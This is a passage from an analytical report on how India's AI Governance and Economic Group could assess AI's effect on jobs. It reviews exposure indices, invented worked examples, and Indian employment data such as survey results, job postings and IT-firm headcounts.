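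The forecast cannot be used to answer Sahney's question because it covers only people who build and run AI systems, and leaves out everyone whose work those systems might take over. Even at the higher figure, the people it covers would make up about 0.2% of Indian workers. The forecast is also older than it looks, because its starting figure must date from about 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Nasscom assumed growth of 15% a year, and at that rate the figure takes five years to double.

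In her February 2026 budget speech, the Finance Minister proposed another body, a standing committee on "Education to Employment and Enterprise". It is mainly concerned with services as a source of growth, jobs and exports, but she also asked it to assess how AI and other new technologies affect jobs and skills. For services, this task is very close to the one MeitY gave the AIGEG ten weeks later. The AIGEG's order does not mention the committee or divide the work between them. The two bodies could check each other's estimates, but they could also each wait for the other, or publish figures that differ only because they define an affected job differently.

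On 30 March 2026, two weeks before the order, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, presented a report from its own inquiry into the impact of AI. Over the course of a year, it heard from MeitY and from officials responsible for power, defence, tourism, farming, sport and civil aviation, among others. Its witness list includes neither the labour ministry nor the skills ministry.

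When the members asked which sectors AI would affect most, MeitY listed innovation contests and areas where AI could solve social problems, such as health and farming. The recommendations in PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* include data centres, AI labs, school courses and university fellowships, but none concerns workers who lose their jobs.

The committee's introduction contains one employment forecast, that AI will add 4.7 million technology jobs in India by 2027. It gives no source, but Inc42 attributed the same number in 2024 to a study by the software company ServiceNow and the education company Pearson. The study also forecast that 16.2 million workers would need new skills. The jobs forecast looks far too high. India's technology industry expected to add 135,000 jobs in fiscal 2026, and at that pace it would take about 35 years to add 4.7 million. Counting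 technology jobs in other industries would shorten that time, but hardly enough to reach the total by 2027.

### The record to December 2026

Unnamed officials gave the first account of the AIGEG's plans for jobs two weeks after the order. They expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. They also said it would give priority to reskilling to limit job losses and hold consultations to identify the affected job profiles. The consultations would be a sensible first step, since the order does not define "job profile". There is no public sign that they have begun.

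In August the skills ministry told the lower house that the government had made no specific assessment of the demand for AI skills or the shortage of workers who have them, according to Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026). The statement concerns employers' demand for AI-trained workers rather than the number of jobs AI will displace, so it does not prove that the AIGEG had done nothing. But a transition plan has to move people towards vacancies, and four months after the order the ministry in charge of training had no estimate of the AI vacancies it was training people for.

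On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that the paper would cover safety and take a "human-first approach" focused on skilling and reskilling. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds that he wanted nobody left behind as the technology advances, though he called safety the most important point and spoke at some length about deepfakes.

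The 30 days ended on 7 November. A month later the paper was still not out, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). This is plausible, because the models improved quickly that autumn, but those improvements also make an early estimate of their effect on jobs more urgent. Even if the paper had been on time, it would not have met the order's requirement. Vaishnaw described it as a basis for regulation, with skills as one theme, and did not promise an estimate of which workers AI will affect or where they live.

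The most substantial recent Indian work on the question is a white paper from IIT Madras, where Ravindran teaches. It appeared in October and uses evidence from outsourcing, manufacturing, sanitation, law and other fields. According to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), its researchers found that AI had changed every job in their sample but had not simply eliminated any. They distinguish between jobs in which AI now does most of the skilled work, with a person mainly checking the results, and jobs in which the person still leads.

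The distinction would help the AIGEG define its job profiles. The finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a job can survive while the number of people doing it halves, as the call-centre example showed. The researchers call for more research on India's labour market. They did not present the paper as work for the AIGEG, and Ravindran's seat on the expert committee does not make it an official assessment.

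No labour market assessment by the group could be found as of 6 December 2026, nearly eight months after the order. No roadmap, classification of AI uses, transition plan, commissioned study or record of a meeting could be found either. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, lists only the group's creation in April.

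This is only weak evidence that the group has been idle. The order does not require it to publish minutes or reports, and officials could well have met and started work in private. A ten-year roadmap may reasonably take more than eight months. But the assessment is supposed to come "in advance" of adoption, and companies are already adopting AI without it. An unpublished draft, if one exists, can't yet help a state government, a college or a worker prepare.

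### South Korea's committee

In 2026, South Korea gave a similar subject to a very different group, a 17-member committee on AI and work with representatives of labour, business, government and the public interest. The Economic, Social and Labor Council, which advises the president, launched the committee, and Hwang Deok-soon, a former presidential secretary for jobs, chairs it. Its discussions are to last a year, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea launches tripartite committee on AI and labour*.

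The agenda covers how firms adopt AI, how jobs and tasks change, what data employers collect on their workers, and how to support people who have to move to other work. The topic of worker data is close to the limits on worker monitoring that India's Economic Survey proposed and MeitY left out. The council also expects to assess how firms use AI in the workplace, which would give it direct evidence of a kind the AIGEG has no obvious way to collect.

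The Korean committee is also advisory, and a year of dialogue between unions and employers can end without agreement. Its listed membership does not guarantee a seat for a Chief Economic Adviser or budget official, so once the AIGEG has a plan, it may be better placed to get it funded.

India could not simply copy the Korean membership either, because unions and employers' federations mostly represent formal workplaces, where few Indians work. A woman who stitches blouses at home has no employer to negotiate with. To hear from workers like her, an Indian committee would need a member from an organisation such as the Self-Employed Women's Association, a trade union of women in informal work.

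## Identifying the occupations most exposed to AI

The order asks the AIGEG for the "job profiles affected". The group has published no such list, but it could draft one fairly quickly from public data because economists have a standard method. They divide each occupation into tasks, score the tasks on AI's ability to do them, and combine the scores with employment figures. The results are a ranking of occupations by exposure and an estimate of how many people work in the most exposed ones.

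### From tasks to workers

The calculation has five steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation. Most researchers use O*NET, an American government database that draws on worker surveys and expert reports.
2. Score each task for what AI can do. In a widely used scheme by Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes at the same quality, 0.5 if that would also require software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.
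3. Weight each task by its share of the worker's time, or by its importance, and add up the weighted scores.
4. Match the scored occupations to India's National Classification of Occupations (NCO), whose codes the PLFS uses.
5. Multiply by the number of people who work in each occupation, according to the PLFS.

The third step gives the occupation's score, E:

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here, s is the score of a task and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so E lies between 0 (AI can help with nothing) and 1 (AI can help with everything).

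The bank employee in the earlier example scored 88% because she spent seven of her eight hours on tasks that AI could do or speed up. That score counted her two hours on disputed charges in full, although AI only assists with them. Counting those hours at half would lower her score to 75%, even with no change in her work or the software.

To turn scores into a share of the workforce, researchers choose a cut-off above which an occupation counts as exposed:

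exposed share = workers in occupations with E at or above the cut-off ÷ all workers

The matching in step 4 loses detail because the PLFS records occupations by three-digit codes, which sort all Indian work into about 130 groups. Analysts using American scores must convert them to these codes and average the scores of the detailed occupations within each group. If a group contains both highly exposed and barely exposed occupations, its average score won't accurately describe either.

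Comparisons over time are harder still, because the survey switched from the 2004 version of the codes to the 2015 version in 2021–22, and the official conversion table requires more detailed codes than the survey records. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ashoka University, provides a public three-digit conversion table, so the AIGEG would not have to build its own.

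### An invented example with 100 workers

This table uses invented numbers to describe a small town with 100 workers in four occupations. The last two columns are for an adjustment explained below.

| Occupation (invented) | Workers | Exposure | Complementarity | Adjusted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Accounts clerks | 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Shop assistants | 25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
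| Farm workers | 60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The clerks spend 50% of their time entering invoices (scored 1), 40% chasing late payments (scored 0.5) and 10% filing paper (scored 0). Weighted by time, these scores add up to 0.50 + 0.20 + 0, or 0.70.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lawyers and clerks count as exposed, which is 15% of workers. A cut-off of 0.75 leaves only the lawyers, or 5%, while a cut-off of 0.25 adds the shop assistants, for a total of 40%. Some studies use no cut-off and report the average score of all workers, which here is 21.5%. An official could truthfully give any of these four figures for the same town, so an exposure estimate means little without its cut-off.

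### Adjusting for complementarity

Lawyers rank first in exposure to AI, although few people would expect them to lose their jobs before clerks do. Lawyers have to appear in court, answer for mistakes and keep their clients' trust, and AI that drafts documents may leave them more time for this work. Economists use the term "complementarity" for how much more likely AI is to help workers in an occupation than to replace them.

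A simple adjustment reduces exposure in proportion to complementarity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − complementarity)

IMF economists introduced a similar formula in 2023. They estimated complementarity from features of the work such as the seriousness of errors, responsibility for other people, face-to-face contact and the training required.

In the invented town, lawyers fall from first place to third, behind clerks and shop assistants. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the clerks still count as exposed, and the exposed share drops from 15% to 10%. The AIGEG might do better to keep the two scores separate and report that ten exposed workers have low complementarity and five have high. That would be closer to the order's request for the "extent of automation and augmentation".

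Rating an occupation's complementarity takes more judgement than rating its exposure. Lawyers' complementarity score, for example, depends partly on rules about who may appear in court, which Parliament could change. AI that helps workers can also reduce the number of jobs. If it lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases, a town needs half as many lawyers unless more people go to court.

The score is also the same for everyone in an occupation. Senior lawyers argue cases, while juniors do much of the research and drafting that AI can take over, so a single figure for "lawyers" could hide a serious problem for new graduates. The Stanford payroll data showed such a difference between young and experienced workers in the same exposed occupations. The AIGEG could score entry-level posts separately, but it would have to use age as a proxy because the PLFS codes do not distinguish them.

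### Estimates for India

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, built the current index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. They started from Polish data. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, reports that the work drew on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. International experts then discussed the scores over several rounds. Aix-Marseille University explains that the researchers used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

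The index has six classes: "not exposed", "minimal exposure" and four gradients of rising exposure (Gmyrek, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*). About 25% of the world's workers have some exposure and 3.3% are in the top class, according to *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025).

*The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) matches the ILO index and two American indices to India's PLFS for 2025. Its measure of high exposure averages 3.8% across 449,041 workers, or about 23 million people if that holds for the whole workforce. The average is 16.6% in a smaller group of 82,830, presumably the graduates who are the paper's main subject. The national figure is therefore a poor guide to exposure among the people most likely to apply for office jobs.

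The World Bank's figures are similar. Its economists estimate that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones (Business Today, 2026). For India the figure is 4%, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The newspaper's headline says that AI "has affected" these jobs, but the figure very probably counts jobs that AI could automate, as the World Bank's figure for developing countries does, rather than jobs it has already affected.

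These figures are low mainly because of the kind of work Indians do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) combines the ILO's exposure scores with employment data for 141 countries. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of workers in the United States but only 14% in India. In the Ashoka study's PLFS figures, 56% of people aged 15 to 59 work and about 8% work in these four groups, which also comes to about 14% of workers. Most highly exposed occupations belong to these groups, so 14% of workers, or about 86 million people, is a rough ceiling for high exposure in India today.

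Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. It expects AI to cause fewer job losses in India than in other countries because physical work is less exposed, while services are increasingly affected, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026).

For its autumn 2026 outlook for Asia, the International Monetary Fund sorted 40 million online job postings from 19 Asian economies by the occupation's exposure to AI, then compared demand over time. Business Standard's *Shifts in labour market* (2026), an editorial on the study, reports that demand for the more exposed occupations has fallen by nearly 10% since November 2022. This figure measures the change in advertised vacancies across Asia, not the share of Indian jobs exposed to AI. Online postings also miss most of the informal work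 that Indians do.

Farm work is less exposed to AI, but the editorial notes that India hopes to move people out of it and into manufacturing and services, where AI could make it harder to create jobs. Exposure estimates count only the jobs people have now. They would either class a farmer's daughter who is studying accounting as unexposed because of her father's work or leave her out, although she may be one of the people AI affects most.

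### Which occupations, and who already uses AI

Ahmed and colleagues name the occupations at both ends of the ranking. They used two American indices, one by Eloundou and colleagues and one by Felten and colleagues, who had people rate how well AI matches human abilities such as comprehension. Among non-farm wage earners, the following groups are in the top ten on both:

- software and database professionals;
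- numerical clerks, who do accounting, audit and ledger work;
- mathematicians and actuaries;
- business and finance professionals;
- associate professionals, who do technical and administrative support work.

The least exposed occupations include construction labourers, cleaners, food preparation assistants, welders and building finishers. The ranking leaves out farmers and the self-employed, so it covers well under half of India's workers.

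Ahmed and colleagues compared these scores with real use, as measured by the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analyzes users' conversations to estimate which occupations' tasks they use its AI for. This usage has a correlation of 0.76 with exposure on Felten's index and 0.84 on Eloundou's, where 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in step. People broadly use AI for work in the occupations that researchers expected it to reach.

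This is good evidence for the ranking but weak evidence for the share of workers who are exposed. If every occupation's exposure doubled, the correlations would stay the same, but many more workers would count as exposed under a fixed cut-off. Anthropic also uses the American task database that underlies both indices to sort conversations, so the comparison is not fully independent. And the users of one company's models, many of whom are programmers, are not representative of Indian workers.

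One advantage of usage data over the other measures is that they show whether people hand over a task or work through it with the AI. Kumar and Narayanan's *AI and the Future of Work in India* cites an early Anthropic study in which 57% of tasks were of the second kind, called augmentation. That study covered conversations with a chatbot, and the share could be quite different for agents that work on their own.

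The exposure figures mostly measure different things. The estimates near 4% count only the most exposed jobs, the ILO's 25% counts jobs worldwide with any exposure, and the 14% counts everyone in office and knowledge work, whatever their tasks. The AIGEG could reduce the confusion by publishing two shares for India, one for some exposure and one for high exposure, along with the cut-offs and the number of people in each.

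### The four levels of the IIT Madras white paper

An occupation's exposure score is calculated directly from its tasks. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, an October 2026 white paper from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, adds the job as a level between the task and the occupation, and the labour-market outcome as a level after the occupation, according to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026).

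One of its Indian cases is entry-level work in IT, outsourcing, finance and professional services. Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, a Japanese summary of The Hindu's article on the paper, gives password resets, basic contract review and routine code as examples of tasks that AI can automate. A new recruit at a support desk illustrates how the levels differ:

- **Task:** software resets the passwords that she used to reset.
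- **Job:** her employer gives her other work, perhaps checking the software and dealing with the cases it gets wrong.
- **Occupation:** some employers redesign the role in this way and others need fewer support staff, while new roles appear, such as the "AI escalation specialist" who takes over difficult cases.
- **Labour-market outcome:** hiring and pay for support staff rise or fall, depending on how many employers choose each course and how much support their customers want.

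An exposure index captures the first of these changes but does not predict the others. According to Deshmukh, the white paper leaves open whether Indian firms will redesign junior posts or hire fewer juniors. It adds that existing surveys do not track whether the new roles are steady jobs or piecework.

Automating junior work also removes training, a loss that no index records. The researchers describe junior posts as an "apprenticeship", webindia123 reports, because many small routine tasks teach the judgement that a senior post requires. If software takes over the resets and simple contracts, a firm may save money for several years before it finds that it has trained nobody to supervise the software.

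The researchers also found five reasons employers automate: to cut costs, to do what only the most advanced AI can do, to meet regulations, to remove people from dangerous work, and to repair service after an earlier attempt at automation failed. Two occupations with the same score may therefore need different policies. The researchers recommend support for displaced workers when the motive is cost, and funding that does not depend on savings when the motive is safety. The AIGEG could record the likely motive beside each score, since it must next decide what to do about the jobs on the list.

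### Tasks from Poland and America

The four best-known indices that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed all use American task data, and the ILO's index uses mostly Polish data. India has no comparable database. If an accounts clerk in a small Indian firm also deals with the tax office in person, makes tea for visitors and carries cash to the bank, the American task list overstates her exposure. The list could also understate clerks' exposure, for example if an Indian bank has divided its work so finely that some clerks only type.

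*The Privilege of Exposure* compares the indices' rankings of the 130 Indian groups and finds a correlation of 0.92 between the two American indices, and of 0.81 to 0.83 between each of them and the ILO's. The choice of index therefore matters little for the ranking. But all three assume that Indians do the same tasks as foreigners with the same job title, and if that assumption is wrong, all three are wrong despite their agreement.

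Exposure also depends on language. The white paper reports that AI for Indian languages does worse in subtle conversations and when speakers switch between languages, according to Deshmukh. So an agent in Gurugram who takes calls in English from London is more exposed than a colleague who takes them in a mixture of Hindi and Punjabi, but the PLFS gives both the same occupation code.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) includes an index that Chen and colleagues made for China's own classification of occupations. Ahmed and colleagues want India to go further and build an equivalent of the American task database. Covering all 130 occupation groups would take years, but the AIGEG does not need them all. It could remove much of the uncertainty with a survey asking a few thousand workers in the twenty most exposed groups how they spend their day. The National Statistics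 Office already knows how to reach these workers.

Scores also depend on who assigns them. Researchers now often use AI models as raters, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tests how much the choice of model matters by building a British index nine times, each with a different model. It reports every result for each rater and for all nine together. Research and development managers, IT professionals and media professionals rank highest, and basic storage, factory and construction jobs rank lowest. Some of these rankings change with the rater, partly because four of the six occupations have fewer than 40 people in the sample. Small occupations in the PLFS would have the same problem, so the AIGEG should give a range for each score and put little weight on whether an occupation ranks eighth or twelfth.

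### Scores from older models

Felten and colleagues published their index in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, as one of their raters. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so these earlier scores are almost certainly too low for programming, and probably for other computer work.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers one way to update exposure scores as AI improves. It recalculates the scores for successive stages of AI capability and compares the changes with how many American workers in 141 occupations use generative AI. The AIGEG could do the same each year. The TPEC's job already includes reporting on new AI capabilities, and the AIGEG could use those reports to decide which scores to revise.

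Revision alone may not be enough, because agents also weaken the assumption that a job is the sum of its tasks. The clerks in the invented town spend 10% of their time filing paper, which scores 0. If an agent handles each invoice from arrival to payment, nobody needs to file the paper, and the task disappears even though AI still can't do it. The IIT Madras researchers expect that AI may come to change whole workflows rather than single tasks. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a review by an EU agency, makes the related criticism that exposure studies often miss the redesign of whole processes.

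Most indices also cover only AI that works with language, images or code. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* scores American job postings and averages the scores by occupation. Refuse collectors get 0.035 and textile pressers 0.057, among the lowest scores. Yet the IIT Madras researchers found that AI had changed Indian jobs in sanitation, among other fields, and robot operator is one of the new roles they describe. Machines that use other kinds of AI may still affect an occupation that has a low score for exposure to generative AI.

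### Low wages

Exposure scores measure whether AI can do a task, while a firm also asks whether it would save money. The European Training Foundation's review concludes that theoretical measures often overestimate job losses for this reason. The difference should be larger in India, where labour is cheap. Automation pays when

price of the software < share of the work it takes over × cost of the worker

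Suppose, using invented figures, that software costs 10,000 rupees a month for each clerk and takes over 40% of the clerk's work. It saves money only if a clerk costs more than 25,000 rupees a month. Women in regular salaried work earned an average of 18,353 rupees a month in 2025, so at that wage a firm would do better to keep its clerks. An American firm, which pays far higher wages, would save money by buying the same software.

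The protection that low wages give Indian workers may not last. If the software's price halves, the break-even wage falls to 12,500 rupees, and buying it makes financial sense in India too. Low wages are therefore a reason to expect automation later in India than in America. The AIGEG could estimate how much later for each occupation if it collected the prices that Indian firms pay. No Indian study among the main exposure estimates does this.

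Call centres may adopt AI with little delay. *AI Adoption* (Goswami, Krishna and Chawla, 2024), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, lists the tasks of an agent who answers questions about health insurance. She greets the caller, takes the policy number, listens to the question, checks the policy or the claim, judges whether the caller is satisfied, and passes unhappy callers to a senior colleague. The paper describes the technology as mature and its cost as small compared with hiring people. It gives no wage figures, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

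Low wages give Indian workers the least protection from AI when the customer is abroad. A New York bank that uses an Indian contractor compares the price of software with the contractor's whole bill, which covers offices, managers and profit as well as the clerk's salary. The bank may also value having the work done instantly.

### From exposure to displacement

The group could not estimate job losses from an exposure score alone, even one perfectly corrected for Indian tasks, current models and local wages. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the indices cannot distinguish occupations in which AI complements people from those in which it replaces them. A complementarity adjustment is an informed guess about that difference and can be checked only against employment data.

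Early Indian evidence shows why the AIGEG should not assume that the occupations at the top of the ranking will disappear. *AI and Jobs*, a survey of 651 IT firms by the Delhi economic research institute ICRIER, finds that demand is growing most in the occupations most exposed to AI, even as firms slow entry-level hiring. ICRIER's *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, which covers the wider economy, argues that AI's effects on Indian jobs depend critically on policy choices and institutional design.

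## What Indian employment data and forecasts show

Exposure scores rank occupations by what AI could do, so the AIGEG needs employment records to learn what has happened so far. India has several kinds, each covering a different part of the labour market. Records up to early 2026 suggest that hiring has slowed in exposed work, especially for beginners, but they do not show a fall in total employment. It is much less clear how much of the slowdown AI caused.

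### The household survey

The Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) covers farmers, shopkeepers and software engineers alike. But it surveys households, so it doesn't count the posts employers left unfilled. Its occupation codes also don't separate beginners from senior staff.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the growth of 70 occupations with different exposure to AI across seven rounds of the survey, from 2018–19 to 2025. They counted only non-farm wage earners, because self-employment can also rise when people fail to find a job. The most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 0.6% of the working-age population, or about five million people. The least exposed fifth grew by 1.2% or 1.6%, depending on the index, and moderately exposed occupations hardly grew at all.

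So there was no large net loss of exposed jobs over the seven years. But ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through the period, and strong growth before 2023 could hide a decline afterwards.

ICRIER, using the PLFS for a shorter period, found that employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. The numbers of software developers and analysts rose, while those of IT managers and technicians fell. The total is hard to believe because it implies growth of 37% in two years, while revenue growth at listed IT companies was slowing to single digits.

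Sampling error may explain part of that jump. *The Privilege of Exposure* counts 449,041 employed people in the 2025 survey. If about 1% of them work in the technology industry, as they do nationally, the sample has roughly 4,500 such workers. Even with ideal random sampling, an estimate of the industry's size would have a margin of error of about 3%. The true margin is larger because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households. Nasscom put the industry's growth in fiscal 2026 at 2.3%. The PLFS could not reliably detect a change of that size, let alone one confined to programmers under 25.

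The survey became more useful in 2025, when the National Statistics Office extended its rotating panel, in which interviewers return to the same households, from cities to rural areas. With enough rounds, researchers could track people who leave jobs exposed to AI and see whether they find other work. The quarterly results for 2026 show falling unemployment, but the technology industry is too small for these results to show much about jobs there.

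### Provident-fund records

The Employees' Provident Fund Organisation publishes monthly counts of people who join, leave and rejoin its retirement scheme, broken down by age and industry. These counts do not depend on a sample. A first-time member in their early twenties is usually a new recruit, so the counts are a better guide to entry-level hiring than the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS).

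The figures have three main limitations. Small employers are mostly outside the scheme. The published figures do not give occupations, so a bank's new programmer and its new security guard look the same. Membership also rises when a firm registers existing workers, even though this creates no jobs.

ICRIER, the World Bank, and Ahmed and colleagues all used other data for their main results. The AIGEG could add much to the evidence by asking the fund to match its records to occupations, even if only for the few hundred largest employers of office staff.

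### Online job postings

The most detailed comparison of more and less exposed work in India uses job advertisements. The World Bank (2025) analysed 28 million online postings from August 2020 to February 2025, collected by Lightcast, a labour-market data company. They cover South Asia, but the vast majority are Indian. The economists compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using this model:

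log(postings) = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after

"After" is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 from then on. The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, such as employers always advertising for more programmers than actuaries. The month effect removes changes common to all occupations. The coefficient β then measures how much more or less postings changed for each extra unit of exposure.

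According to a World Bank press release (2025), postings for the jobs most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it fell by around 20% relative to other occupations. Postings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators, whose work is among the least exposed. Lawyers, teachers and architects are also highly exposed, but AI is more likely to help than replace them, and their postings followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

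These falls are relative, so the number of postings can still have risen. Suppose postings for machine operators and call-centre agents both started at 100. If postings for machine operators rose to 150, those for call-centre agents would have reached 114, which is 24% fewer but still an increase. In the Bank's data, postings for the most exposed and most replaceable occupations grew by 41% on average, against 96% for the least exposed.

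The slowdown was concentrated in entry-level jobs. Entry-level postings for jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those for jobs as exposed as an electrician's, while there was no change for more senior posts. The Bank also found that demand fell in exposed jobs that required only secondary schooling, but not in those that required a degree. New engineering graduates have a degree but no experience, so the two results suggest different prospects for them.

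After ChatGPT's release, job postings in outsourced business services grew 35% more slowly than in other work, and wages fell 8% relative to other jobs. Yet exports kept growing, and a later World Bank presentation (2026) describes a surge in outsourcing exports alongside job losses among younger workers with upper-middle skills. Weak foreign demand is therefore a poor explanation for the overall slowdown in outsourcing jobs, although it may explain what happened at particular firms.

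The Bank calls its estimate causal because Indian employers had no control over when ChatGPT was released, but some of the 20% relative fall in postings is probably the end of the pandemic boom in digital services. The comparison period, from August 2020 to November 2022, includes that boom, when employers were probably advertising for unusually many programmers and support staff. Those postings would have dropped back even without AI, and controlling for month doesn't remove a boom confined to certain occupations. The relative fall also began immediately after the release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot.

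The Bank's literature review also cites evidence of an effect before generative AI. In a study of India from 2010 to 2019, growing demand for AI skills in services reduced other job postings and wage offers, especially for highly skilled work.

Job postings also have limits as a measure of employment. Managers and professionals account for 73% of the Lightcast sample but only 8% of the region's workers. One advertisement may be for one job or fifty. Indian IT companies also recruit many graduates directly from colleges, and this hiring, the kind that matters most to young engineers, may never appear on a job site.

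Separately, demand for AI skills is rising. The share of South Asian job postings related to AI rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* The Free Press Journal reported that in September 2025, almost 39% of Indian data and analytics postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI, as did 23% of those in software development. Many of these postings are probably not additional jobs, because employers can add "AI" to the descriptions of jobs they would have advertised anyway.

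### Headcount at the IT companies

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) uses published headcount and revenue to compare 13 listed Indian IT companies from fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2025, with 180 yearly observations. It measures each company's exposure to AI by averaging the American task scores for its lines of business, weighted by the size of each line.

The highly exposed companies increased their staff by 8.3% a year before the 2022 shock and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Companies that do engineering research and development, which are less exposed, kept increasing their staff by about 7.7% a year.

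The statistical model gives a weaker result. It accounts for lasting differences between companies and for events that affect all of them in a given year. In the full data, net hiring slowed by 0.4 percentage points more at companies with exposure one standard deviation higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the observations with more reliable headcounts, the effect was 3.9 points and statistically significant. An earlier wave of AI in 2015–16 had no such effect.

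The result is fragile because it depends so heavily on which observations are included, and 13 companies are too few for reliable standard errors. The comparison also has the same weakness as the Bank's. Engineering companies often work for carmakers and industrial firms, while the more exposed companies depend more on banks and retailers. If banks cut their technology budgets, the exposed companies would slow their hiring even if nobody used AI.

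ICRIER examined the accounts of about 750 IT firms and found that wages rose from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2021 to about 49% in fiscal 2024, then stayed at that level in 2025. If firms had been replacing staff with AI on a large scale, that share should have fallen. But a firm's total wage bill can rise even as it hires fewer beginners, if it pays experienced staff more.

Nasscom's estimate of 135,000 additional jobs is still the best available total for fiscal 2026, but that fiscal year ended before the most capable AI agents of 2026 arrived.

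### What firms and workers report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, ICRIER interviewed 651 people at about 620 IT firms in ten cities, most of them in person. It had approached nearly 6,500, so about one in ten responded.

Asked whether AI had changed how many workers they were hiring, 65% said that they were hiring fewer, 24% said more and 11% saw no major change. The survey also asked how employment had changed at each level over the previous two years:

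| Level | Firms reporting a decrease | No change | Firms reporting an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 82% | 4% |

Managers had to judge AI's effect to answer the question about hiring. They may not know that effect, and may exaggerate it if they want to look modern. The question about levels doesn't mention AI, so the 55% includes firms that cut junior staff for other reasons, such as losing a client.

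ICRIER found no evidence of large-scale job losses. Its survey supports this only in part, because it recorded the direction of change but not the number of jobs. It also counted every firm equally, so a start-up that hired three more graduates offsets a company that hired three thousand fewer. Among firms with revenue of at least 5 billion rupees, 60% reported fewer entry-level staff and 20% reported more, a wider gap than among smaller firms. Because the largest companies employ so many people, the simple average probably understates the decline in junior jobs.

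In ICRIER's survey, demand grew most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Respondents rated the exposure of 14 occupations from 1 to 5 and said how demand for each had changed. Across the occupations, the average exposure rating accounted for about half of the variation in the average change in demand. ICRIER's explanation is that AI makes programmers more productive, which lowers the price of software, so customers buy more of it. Firms cut staff first in departments that don't bring in revenue, such as human resources.

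That could well be right, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because ICRIER notes that firms may be applying AI where demand is already growing fastest. The answers also contradict each other. Clerks and secretaries came out slightly ahead on the demand scale, yet when ICRIER asked which roles the industry was phasing out because of AI, respondents named data entry and clerical work most often (32%), followed by manual testing (15%) and entry-level programming (13%). An occupation as broad as "software developer" can grow while its most junior posts disappear.

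OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff. ICRIER says it accepts no funding that dictates its research agenda. The low response rate is probably a bigger problem, since managers at firms that were doing badly may have been less willing to talk.

Surveys of workers mostly measure worry. ICRIER cites a Microsoft survey in which 74% of Indian workers feared that AI could replace their jobs, and another survey in which 49% of millennials feared losing theirs within three to five years. Such fears can affect what people study and whether they change employer, but they don't show how many jobs have been lost. Asking workers which tasks they had stopped doing in the past year would be more informative.

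### Fewer recruits, or more dismissals

Most of this evidence concerns recruitment, and a firm can shrink considerably without dismissing anyone. The arithmetic is simple:

change in headcount = recruits − people who leave − people dismissed

A hypothetical IT firm has 10,000 employees. When the job market is strong, 20% of them leave each year, mostly for better-paid jobs elsewhere, so the firm has to recruit 2,000 people to stay the same size. If the market weakens and only 12% leave, the firm needs 1,200 recruits, a drop of 40%, although it has as much work as before and has dismissed nobody.

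Now suppose AI lets the firm do the same work with 3% fewer people. It needs 300 fewer employees, so it recruits 900. A graduate would see a 55% fall in hiring, but AI accounts for only 300 of the 1,100 missing posts. The other 800 are missing because fewer existing staff left.

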